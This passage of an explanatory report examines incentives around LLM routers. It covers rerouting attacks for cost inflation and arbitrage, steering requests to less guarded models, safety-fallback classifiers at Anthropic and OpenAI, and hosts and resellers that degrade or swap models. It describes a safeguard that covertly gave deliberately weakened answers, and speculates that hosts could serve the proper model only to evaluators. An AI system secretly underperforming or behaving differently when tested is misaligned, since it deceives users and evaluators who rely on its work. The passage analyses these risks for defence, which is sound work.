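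Pushing queries down to the weak model was harder. The attacker who could read scores moved between 10% and 95% of the strong model's maths queries to the weak model, depending on the router. In the worst case, the system's score on the problems fell from 38 to 15. With one router, however, the same method sent more queries to the strong model on two other sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues think that strange added text tends to make a question look more complex, which makes it easier to push queries to the strong model than to the weak one.

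### How much better are the answers?

A router sends a query to the weak model because it predicts that the weak model is good enough. If the prediction is right, rerouting the query costs the company money and doesn't benefit the user. Arbitrage is therefore most worthwhile against a router that makes many mistakes.

How much rerouting raised scores varied widely between experiments. In Shafran and colleagues' main tests, the two models were almost equally good at multiple-choice questions, and rerouting barely changed the results. The strong model was much better at school maths, and scores rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. With GPT-4 as the strong model, they rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Zhang and colleagues also found large gains in maths, with scores rising from 33–38 to 55–58, about as high as when the strong model answered everything.

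All of these tests started with about half of the queries going to the weak model, including many it could not answer. In practice, a company that saw its router make so many mistakes would have a reason to change the setting even without an attack.

Suppose the strong model gives a noticeably better answer to one in ten of the 800 rerouted queries in the earlier example. The user gets 80 better answers a day, which cost the company $14.40, or 18 cents each. If the user could tell which 80 answers were poor, putting those questions to the strong model would cost $1.60 at the host's price, and for many people that would be simpler than attacking a router.

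If $0.98 is a typical preparation cost, a user who saves $12 a day would recover it in about two hours, again leaving out computing time. The main deterrent is what the user could lose. Someone with a few dozen questions risks perhaps a cheap subscription, but also saves little. The people with the most to gain would run automated queries through one account or resell the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, lists automated data extraction, account sharing and reselling access among the uses its terms prohibit.

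### Why would an outsider bother?

Cost inflation has a weaker motive, and how weak depends on what the outsider can already do.

An outsider who only wants to run up the company's bill does not need to trick the router, because any user of the application can send it hard questions. In the example, 1,000 hard questions that the router correctly sends to the strong model cost the company $20, the same as 1,000 easy questions with added text. Longer questions would cost more. A spending cap limits the loss whether or not the router is tricked.

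For both cost escalation and quality hijacking, Zhang and colleagues instead assume a middleman who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them before they reach the router. This would be a serious breach. The attacker could already read every query, including any passwords, contracts or medical details in it, and change its meaning. It is puzzling that they would use this access to make a company spend an extra $14.40 per 1,000 queries, since they would receive none of the money.

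Quality hijacking makes even less financial sense. If the middleman sends all 1,000 queries in the example to the weak model, the company's daily bill falls from $5.60 to $2. The company's customers get worse answers, but the middleman could have achieved that more directly by altering their questions.

When all the queries go to the strong model, its host receives $20 instead of $4, while the weak model's host loses $1.60. If the router's operator adds a hypothetical 5% fee, it earns another 72 cents. The strong model's host and the operator therefore have a clear interest in more expensive choices, but a rerouting attack is an awkward way for either to bring them about. The host receives a query only after the router has chosen a model, and the operator can change the router's settings without attacking it.

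That leaves a rival or someone with a grudge. A rival might win customers if the application became unprofitable, ran out of budget or gave poor answers, but it would share them with every other competitor.

One reason to choose this method, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that it is hard to notice. Each reply comes from a real model and answers the question asked, so neither the customer nor the company sees an obvious fault. A rival that wanted to weaken a competitor over months might value this more than a single theft of data. But it would need continuing access to the competitor's traffic, and would have to prefer slow damage to anything else it could do with that access. The experiments show that the technique works on several routers, but they give little reason to expect that many people will use it this way.

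### Cases outside experiments

Tang and colleagues warn that others could use their method to inflate costs or avoid paying for a higher tier, but they do not report anyone doing so. Zhang and colleagues mention one incident outside the laboratory, in which a user pushed the GPT-5 router towards a less secure model, but it concerned safety rather than access to a more expensive model. In these papers, rerouting attacks for arbitrage or cost inflation appear only in experiments.

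There is better evidence that flat prices create the opportunity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router considered explicit requests for harder thinking along with the complexity of the question, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI's GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* reports that an OpenAI researcher told users on Reddit how to ask for harder thinking.

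ChatGPT Plus subscribers could manually select Thinking mode for up to 3,000 messages a week. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that automatic switches to Thinking did not count towards this limit and could continue after a user had reached it. Subscribers could therefore get Thinking mode without using their allowance by asking for more thought in the message instead of selecting the mode from the menu.

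This had the same financial effect as arbitrage, but the users deceived no one, since OpenAI had offered and explained the feature. The overall limit of 160 GPT-5 messages every three hours restricted how much anyone could gain. The number of people who deliberately used the difference is unknown.

In June 2026, OpenAI still did not count automatic switches towards the limits on manual use. The exemption mattered most on the cheap Go plan, which allowed only ten messages every five hours when a user selected Thinking.

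By late October this opportunity had mostly gone, because Plus and Pro users chose the thinking level themselves, within set limits. Free and Go users could still press a button for more thinking, but OpenAI used the same small model for this, so asking no longer got them a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues quote an estimate that the GPT-5 router saved OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. An attack on a simple router can at most cancel the saving, so this would also be the most that all of ChatGPT's users together could have added to the company's costs.

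GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a wider gap between price and cost. Until June 2026, GitHub charged for most use by the request, with a higher rate for more expensive models. When announcing new prices, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a several-hour coding session could cost a user the same amount. It said it had absorbed much of the difference and could not keep doing so.

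Some developers openly discussed saving up large jobs so that a single request would cover as much work as possible, which was an ordinary use of generous pricing. One claimed to have obtained hundreds of millions of tokens this way.

A public bug report to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described a billing fault that let users run an expensive model while GitHub charged them for a cheap or free one. In May 2026 a developer published figures from eight days of real work in which expensive models did most of the difficult tasks at almost no extra charge, and presented this as a saving that the billing rules allowed.

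This is the closest documented case to arbitrage, but users chose the expensive models openly rather than by manipulating a router, and the error was in what GitHub counted. When GitHub announced the new prices, it attributed the change to the growing cost of long sessions and did not mention the error.

Since 1 June, most Copilot plans have charged by the token at each model's listed rate. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credit, which runs out faster if a user moves work to a more expensive model. GitHub left some annual subscribers on the old system until their plans expire, but increased the number of requests it deducts for using certain models. OpenAI and GitHub both reduced opportunities for arbitrage by changing what users could choose and how much of their usage they paid for. These changes work even if a router remains easy to fool.

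## Who gains when a request is answered by a less guarded model?

Models on the same service can differ in their safeguards as well as their price. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and often add separate programs that check requests and replies. Whether someone gets forbidden help can therefore depend on which model receives the request.

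### The least guarded model within reach

Suppose a service has a strong model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests and a weak model that refuses 80%. If the router happens to send 90% of these requests to the strong model, the service as a whole refuses

(0.9 × 99%) + (0.1 × 80%) = 97.1%.

An average failure rate can understate the risk from someone who can manipulate the router. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a tester sends a sample of forbidden requests and the service complies with about 3% of them. Someone who could steer every request to the weak model would succeed 20% of the time. The service's protection against that person depends on the least guarded model they can reach with a given request.

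What they gain also depends on how good the help is. If *p* is the chance that a model helps and *v* is what its help is worth to the misuser, steering a request to the weak model pays when

*p*(weak) × *v*(weak) > *p*(strong) × *v*(strong).

In the example, the weak model is 20 times as likely to help, so an attacker gains by steering a request to it if its help is worth more than a twentieth as much as the strong model's. A single forbidden fact may be worth about the same from either model, but help with a long attack on a well-defended network may be worth far less from the weak one.

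In August 2025 the security company Adversa AI claimed that users could manipulate ChatGPT's router into sending a request to an older, less guarded model, according to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*. OpenAI does not seem to have answered the claim publicly. Adversa's researchers, who were testing the live product, inferred that different models were replying because ChatGPT refused some requests inconsistently, but a single model can also be inconsistent. SecurityWeek does not report that anyone had used the method to cause harm. In experiments on other routers, Zhang and colleagues found it harder to push queries down to a weak model than up to a strong one.

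Adversa's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, suggested putting a safety check in front of the router, making every model behind it equally safe, or ideally both. ChatGPT's paying users now mostly choose the model themselves, so they have less reason to trick a router, and safety depends more on how well OpenAI guards each model they can choose.

A misuser who will settle for a less capable model can also look for one outside the routed service. OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Tricking a router is worth the trouble only if it gives access to a better model than those.

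### Routing as the safeguard

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also routing risky requests away from their strongest models to weaker ones, because they considered the strongest models capable enough to be dangerous in some fields. In this design, called safety fallback, the weaker model may have looser safeguards than the strong one. The companies accept this because the weaker model can do less damage.

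Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explained that requests on any topic related to biology or cybersecurity would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the process works for developers who buy access to the Fable models and several others:

1. The developer sends a request and turns on fallback for it. Without that setting, a flagged request comes back as a refusal.
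2. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise risky content, check the request and the reply. They may flag it before the model has written anything or partway through.
3. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic's system runs it again on the model that the company recommends for that type of risk. The developer can instead name up to three models to try in order. Some types of risk have no recommended fallback, and then the refusal stands.
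4. The second model answers, or refuses as well. If the first model had already sent the user part of a reply, the second continues from that text.
5. The response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from the other, and usually the type of risk.
6. Later turns in the conversation go straight to the second model. Anthropic keeps this setting for about an hour, storing a digital fingerprint of the conversation instead of its text.

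The last step avoids an attempt that would probably fail, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation. But it also means that one question about a virus can leave the user with the weaker model for later questions on other topics. Bricken and colleagues point out that when an application runs several agents, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to the weaker model. The user may therefore get work from a mixture of models.

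If the strong model is overloaded, the developer receives an error instead of a fallback response, and so can tell an overload from a safety decision.

OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level, and says the company took the precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

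OpenAI monitored traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, then a reasoning model separated harmful and high-risk material from ordinary security work. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to less capable models and to track accounts that repeatedly caused concern.

OpenAI's current policy is different for developers who connect their own software to its models. *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes this policy, does not mention rerouting. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the model, and requests then return an error. If a developer attaches a separate identifier to each user, OpenAI can suspend one person after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour can cause the developer's whole organisation to lose access.

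Codex has separate safeguards, and an OpenAI help page from June 2026 describes how they work with GPT-5.6. When a request needs extra safety checks, the user sees a message saying so and can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these checks. OpenAI offers the less guarded model presumably because it considers Luna's help less dangerous. The user has to choose to switch, and OpenAI promises that this control will not change models silently.

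### Why a misuser now wants to stay with the strong model

Safety fallback reverses the misuser's incentive. Suppose the strong model's help is worth 100 units to a misuser and the weak model's is worth 20. The first row below uses the refusal rates from the earlier example. In the second row, each model helps with 10% of the misuser's requests that reach it, and a classifier adds protection by moving flagged requests to the weak model.

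| Design | Expected value from the strong model | Expected value from the weak model | Model the misuser wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model is less guarded | 1% × 100 = 1 | 20% × 20 = 4 | Weak |
| Safety fallback | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 20 = 2 | Strong |

The design works only while the weaker model can give a malicious user little help, and weaker models keep improving. Two months after launch, biology requests to Fable 5 were falling back to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. Opus 5 now also has its own safety classifiers.

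Anthropic is concerned that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have biological and chemical weapons programmes, and believes that sophisticated actors try to hide their aims. The motive for keeping a weapons-related request with Fable 5 is easy to see and is a reason for caution, but Anthropic does not describe any case in which someone tried to do so.

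Honest users want the strong model too, and they bear most of the false alarms because there are so many more of them. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests come from misusers. A classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would then come from a misuser.

These errors are hard to avoid because harmful and useful work can look the same. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or from a thief. Anthropic points out that scientists making live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

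Both companies knowingly accepted many false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. OpenAI set its cybersecurity monitor to catch as much as possible, even if that meant flagging honest users. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the replies it flagged were harmful or high-risk. The monitor caught 78% of the prompts and 89% of the replies it should have flagged. The examples included borderline cases and some that an earlier version had missed, so the figures do not measure how often the monitor was wrong in everyday use.

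Few figures on everyday use have been published. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved classifier had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, but it did not give the starting rate. A cut of that size would reduce a starting rate of 2% of all requests to 0.3%, or a rate of 10% to 1.5%. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic" from developers.

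Even a low overall rate of rerouting can be a serious problem for one profession. After the August update, people could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

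The effects can also reach an account's later requests. If an account sends many risky-looking requests in a short time, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything that account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. The checks are temporary, but further suspicious activity extends them. A security worker who carries on with the job could therefore face weeks of delays, unless OpenAI approves them for its trusted access scheme, which requires proof of identity.

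The financial effect of a false alarm is smaller. Anthropic charges for each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it, so a customer whose request falls back to Opus pays Opus's rate for the answer, although Anthropic also charges for some refused requests.

### Should users know when a safeguard changes the answer?

Users of Fable 5 could see when a biology or cybersecurity request went to a weaker model, but another safeguard was initially hidden. When Fable 5 detected a request related to advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Fable 5 still wrote the reply, so users could not detect the safeguard from the model's name. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page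 system card, a document of safety disclosures.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid helping those most willing to break the company's terms. AI researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, and by the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, warning that users might see more false alarms as the company adjusted its classifiers.

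Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, so a safeguard against AI research also protects its business. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that the company was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

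Someone who pays for Fable 5 needs to know whether they are getting its best work. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might spend days on a bad design, or abandon a good idea because the model made it look unpromising. The affected requests were a small share of traffic, but they all came from one field, so anyone in that field who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. People who know about a false alarm can also report it, which helps the company improve the classifier.

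Keeping the switch secret helps against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. A misuser who sees the switch learns that the system flagged the request, and Anthropic's responses usually also state the type of risk detected. A misuser who receives a plausible but weakened answer may not notice the switch. A company that hides the flag but still names the weaker model reveals the switch anyway.

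On balance, the case for making safeguards visible seems stronger. A hidden safeguard harms every honest user it wrongly flags, and those users have no way to object. A visible one gives misusers some information, but a company can still watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account, as OpenAI does.

A switch that is visible to the developer may not be visible to the user, who sees only what the application displays. At launch, developers could also easily miss a switch, because a streamed reply had no marker of it if a classifier acted before any text had appeared. Bricken and colleagues advised developers to check the usage record at the end. Anthropic now puts the marker at the start of such replies.

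OpenAI has been less consistent. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an individual's investigation from September 2025, found that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model with "safety" in its name. OpenAI was testing this routing on sensitive conversations. Users had not agreed to the change, and they exposed it a day before the head of ChatGPT explained it. When OpenAI later removed the router from its free and cheapest plans, those plans also lost the safety routing. According to The Decoder, the company justified the loss by pointing to better safety scores for its standard model, GPT-5.2 Instant.

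The cybersecurity rerouting of February 2026 also began without clear notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user posted a log from 12 February listing GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. The log alone does not establish the reason for the switch, but a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, confirms that security checks were rerouting some users. OpenAI planned to notify these users in all versions of Codex.

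In August 2026, ChatGPT users complained in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, that a small model was answering them while the screen still showed GPT-5.6 Sol. Their reports are unverified. Someone replying on behalf of OpenAI's team said that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, even for paying customers, but declined to describe the checks in detail. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists possible causes unrelated to dangerous requests, such as repeated failed login attempts.

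One user in a related thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, saw a warning that someone else might be using the account. The user called it a false alarm and followed the instructions to secure the account, but was still restricted to the smaller model. The forum reply did not address whether ChatGPT had displayed the wrong model's name.

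## How can a model host win traffic by gaming the router's ranking?

After a customer or router chooses an open-weight model, the router must choose among the hosts that offer it. The hosts sell nominally the same product, so the router ranks them by price, speed and reliability, and sometimes by measured quality.

A host can move up the ranking by running the model more efficiently and charging less. It can also save money by secretly running a worse copy of the model.

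### Price-weighted selection

Until autumn 2026, OpenRouter's default for ordinary requests depended mostly on price. In mid-October, OpenRouter still documented the rule. The router moved any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue, then picked at random among the cheapest of the others. A host's chance of selection was proportional to 1 divided by the square of its price. If *k* hosts charge *p*₁ to *pₖ*, host *i*'s share is

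(1/*pᵢ*²) / (1/*p*₁² + 1/*p*₂² + … + 1/*pₖ*²).

Suppose three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which gives them about 73%, 18% and 8% of the traffic. If the second host halves its price to $1, its share rises to about 47%. It earns half as much per token on 2.6 times as many tokens, so its revenue rises by about 29%. The other two hosts each lose about 36% of their revenue.

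Cutting prices like this is honest competition, and customers benefit. The host may not, because serving more tokens also costs more. The table adds invented costs to the example and shows what the second host earns from every 100 million tokens customers send to the model.

| Second host's price | Its cost per million tokens | Share of traffic | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 80 cents | 18% | $36.73 | $22.04 |
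| $1 | 80 cents | 47% | $47.37 | $9.47 |
| $2 | 40 cents | 18% | $36.73 | $29.39 |
| $1.50 | 40 cents | 29% | $42.86 | $31.43 |
| $1 | 40 cents | 47% | $47.37 | $28.42 |

At a cost of 80 cents, halving the price more than halves the profit, so the host needs a cheaper way to run the model before a price cut is worthwhile. It becomes manipulation when the host saves money by lowering quality without disclosing it. Better engineering and a degraded copy of the model could both reduce the cost to 40 cents. Because the router's formula contained only the price, both earned the same share of traffic.

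A host could plausibly halve its costs by compressing a model. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models, advertised running costs 50–80% lower. CompactifAI tells customers about the compression, so it is not cheating in this sense.

Most of the gain in the table does not depend on the ranking. The second host makes an extra $7.35 just by lowering its cost, and only another $2.04 by also cutting its price to $1.50. Price-weighted selection matters more for the pressure it puts on other hosts. When the second host cuts its price to $1.50, the first host's share falls from 73% to 64%, even if the first host serves a perfect copy of the model.

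A list price also leaves out how many tokens a host uses to do a job. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter occasionally sees a host use 30% more tokens than the median on the same test tasks. A host that charges $1 and uses 30% more tokens costs the customer as much as one that charges $1.30, but under the old rule the $1 host was 1.69 times as likely to win the request. Oliva suggests looping, padding or a quirk of the host's software as possible causes. In March 2026, OpenRouter raised such cases with the hosts but did not yet use them in its ranking.

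### How much do copies of one model differ?

The gaps between hosts running the same model can be large, especially soon after its release. In August 2025, days after OpenAI published the open model gpt-oss-120b, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each host's copy. Willison lists median scores of 93.3% for each of six hosts, 80% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI.

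Much of the later evidence concerns tool calls, where a small formatting error can make a command fail. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, published a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier so that customers could compare hosts on performance as well as cost and speed (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). The test sends Moonshot's official prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It checks whether the host's model calls tools at the same points and formats the calls correctly.

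In November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls on this test and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Making 13% fewer calls is not necessarily worse, but it means an agent may act differently depending on who runs the model.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot later tested various hosts and found "widespread" differences from its own service. Moonshot traced a significant portion of the complaints to wrong settings, such as the one that controls the randomness of replies. Its new verifier has six tests, including image reading and long mathematical answers, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, and its 2025 newsletter used an outside evaluation to promote its own service.

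OpenRouter has measured the same problem on real traffic. Since August 2025 it has checked tool calls for three faults: invalid formatting, a tool that does not exist, and details that do not fit the tool. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that hosts differed much more on these checks than standard benchmarks would suggest. According to Oliva, the error rate for two of Z.AI's GLM models fell from about 8% to nearer 1% when OpenRouter began sending requests to the better hosts in March 2026. Customers were still using the same models, so most of those errors must have come from the hosts.

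Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the most independent comparison in August 2026, an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. The company runs the official model files on its own machines as a reference, then gives each host the same tests of tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents.

- On gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% in tool calling, against 37% for the reference.
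- On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on reply length scored half the reference or less in hard reasoning.
- On DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

Artificial Analysis chose questions to separate good hosts from bad ones, so the gaps between hosts are probably smaller in everyday use. It also dates each result because a host can change its set-up at any time.

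Customers can miss even large differences between hosts. In 2025, the researcher Arun Jose published a paper on AI models whose written reasoning was sometimes illegible. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the work in April 2026 and found that legibility varied drastically between hosts, even those that appeared to store the model at the same precision. Jose accepted that poor hosting had contaminated the results, according to a July 2026 LessWrong post, *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…*.

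### Faults or deliberate savings?

An honest host can perform very badly by accident. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, free software for running models, and tested it with Moonshot's set of 4,000 requests. The engineer's first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

There were three causes. As a security precaution, vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. It also converted empty messages into a form that Moonshot's template could not handle. And it discarded some usable calls because their labels did not follow the expected pattern.

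Repairs raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but about a quarter of the attempted calls still failed. Some of these failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's own service prevents with an extra program that vLLM did not have. The engineer had nothing to gain from the failures, yet an outside test before the repairs would have shown a host with a success rate below 20%.

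The speed of some repairs also suggests that the faults were accidental. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for more reasoning, which it then fixed. By 20 August 2025, both Azure and another host, Groq, had reached 93.3% on the mathematics test, while Amazon's score had fallen from 83.3% to 80%. Clark found that the gaps between hosts had narrowed considerably by September. Public embarrassment may have hurried the repairs, so their speed does not prove good intentions.

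Quantization is the most obvious way to save money, but it is a poor guide to quality. Oliva reports that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls, and that one host storing a model at 4-bit precision did better than others using 8 bits. Oliva attributes the differences between hosts mostly to the software that extracts tool calls from a model's output. Price is no better a guide. According to the LessWrong post, the most expensive host of Llama 3.3 70B used 8-bit precision, while a cheaper one used the original 16 bits.

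Some of the gaps in hosts' scores would also make little sense as cheating. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring hosts produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. A host that charges by the token earns less when a reply stops early, although shorter replies may let it serve more customers on the same machines.

Artificial Analysis, however, says that hosts trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, as well as making mistakes. Customers often cannot check which trade a host has made. OpenRouter lets them filter hosts by precision, but one of the options is "unknown". The operator of Glama, a smaller service that connects customers to models, wrote in Hacker News' *Kimi vendor verifier* thread that Glama had removed all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The operator named no host and offered no proof in the comment.

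Clark, writing for OpenRouter, believed that none of its hosts had ever intentionally compromised quality. OpenRouter knows these companies well, but it also depends on them for everything it sells.

On this evidence, faults and bad settings account for most of the gaps that anyone has explained. The tests measure what a host delivers, not its motives, so none of them proves that a host secretly degraded a model to climb a ranking. But a fault that began as an accident becomes a choice if the host discovers it and leaves it alone because the faulty copy is cheaper to run. A ranking based on price would not penalise the host for this.

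### How ranking by quality changes the incentive

OpenRouter first responded in October 2025 with Exacto, an optional setting that sent requests only to hosts OpenRouter had selected for good tool calling. One criterion was how often customers had blocked a host. Staff updated the lists by hand, and the setting covered only a few models.

Auto Exacto replaced those lists in March 2026 and became the default for requests that include tools. It compares hosts of the same model on speed, faults in customers' tool calls, and benchmark scores. At launch it sorted them into three groups. Hosts with enough data and no abnormal results came first, then hosts with too little data, then hosts that did unusually badly on any of the three measures. Within each group, the existing order by price still applied.

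Besides the fall in GLM errors, Oliva reports that the error rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's errors fell by 16%, and its score on a simulated airline help desk rose from 69% to 74%. These figures come from the company selling the service and cover only about the first two days.

A host now has less to gain from degrading its model. In the earlier example, a host that secretly halved its costs could raise its profit from $22.04 to $31.43. If it loses all its traffic when the router detects the change, a 30% chance of detection is enough to cancel that gain. An honest host also benefits from spending more on quality, because a cheaper rival with bad results no longer ranks above it.

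The penalty applies only to hosts that do unusually badly, though. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, as it stood at the end of November 2026, the benchmark threshold is two standard deviations below the median score of a model's hosts over about the first 21 days of testing. If the early scores have a median of 70 and a standard deviation of 6, the threshold is 58. A host whose score later slips from 72 to 60 is still above it.

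The threshold stays fixed after those 21 days. For a new model, the 21 days may fall in the launch period, when Oliva says hosts differ most. Early faults would then lower the median, widen the spread, or both, and the threshold would stay lenient after the hosts had fixed the faults.

By late November, OpenRouter had also replaced the price rule for requests without tools. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default now weighs each host's actual price, after discounts for repeated text, against its speed, spare capacity and failure rate. The router splits most of the traffic among the hosts close to the best one and sends a little to those far behind, so that it can detect whether they improve.

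The new default includes quality, but OpenRouter defines it as whether a host's tool calls are well formed. A host that answers plain questions less accurately would not lose traffic on that measure. Quantization can make a model faster, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, and the new default rewards speed, so a host whose answers became less accurate through quantization might even gain traffic.

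### Better service for the testers

Once a test score affects traffic, a host has a reason to do well on the test in particular. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News suggested that a dishonest host might recognise Moonshot's verifier and run the proper model only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. The verifier would still catch accidental errors, which seems to be its main purpose.

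The host would save money by serving a degraded copy while avoiding the loss of rank that should follow. In the example above, the saving is up to $9.39 for every 100 million tokens sent to the model. If customers received a different model altogether, this would also be model substitution. The sources discuss special treatment of tests as a possibility but do not report a host doing it.

According to the podcast Latent Space, Artificial Analysis tests through accounts that do not carry its name, so that companies cannot give it a different model from the one their customers get. Its charts add to the temptation to do this, since at least one of its comparisons of cost and speed includes only hosts that score 90% or more on its accuracy index.

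OpenRouter publishes the names and settings of its two benchmarks. This helps honest hosts find and fix faults, but it also shows dishonest hosts which tests they need to do well on. OpenRouter's checks on customers' own tool calls are harder to cheat because there is no separate test for a host to recognise. But they cover only the form of the call, so a correctly formatted command that books a flight for the wrong day would pass.

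## What can resellers and router operators gain by misreporting what they served?

A customer who buys a reply from a model sees the text and the bill but not the computation, so they cannot tell directly which model ran or how many tokens it used. Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers struggle to judge it even after using it, as with a car repair. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) connects AI model pricing to research on these goods, whose sellers have a reason to change what they supply or charge.

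A reseller can profit by swapping the model, and either a reseller or a host can inflate the token count. Customers often let a router's operator choose the model for them, and the operator can choose the one that suits it.

### The profit in swapping models

Suppose a reseller pays 1.5 cents for a request to the strong model and 0.06 cents for one to the weak model, as in the first pricing example above, and advertises the strong model at 20% off, or 1.2 cents. It loses 0.3 cents on every request it handles honestly. If it secretly sends a share *ε* of requests to the weak model, its average profit per request, in cents, is

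1.2 − [1.5(1 − *ε*) + 0.06*ε*] = 1.44*ε* − 0.3.

The reseller breaks even by swapping the model on about 21% of requests, and makes 1.14 cents per request if it does so on all of them. Swapping on only some requests is harder to notice because most replies are still genuine. A discount does not prove cheating, since the reseller may have a cheaper source of access.

### What tests of live resellers found

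Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers, which they call "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models in places the developers do not serve, such as China, and do not reveal how they get that access. The term excludes marketplaces such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

The researchers found 17 of these services by searching the published code of academic papers. Of 92 projects that used commercial models, 21 relied on at least one unofficial reseller, and a wider search linked the 17 services to 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

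The team tested only three of the 17 resellers, with eight models from each, between September and December 2025. For each of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, a fingerprinting program sent a set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 (46%), the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to sell.

| Model sold | Closest match | Cases |
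|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |

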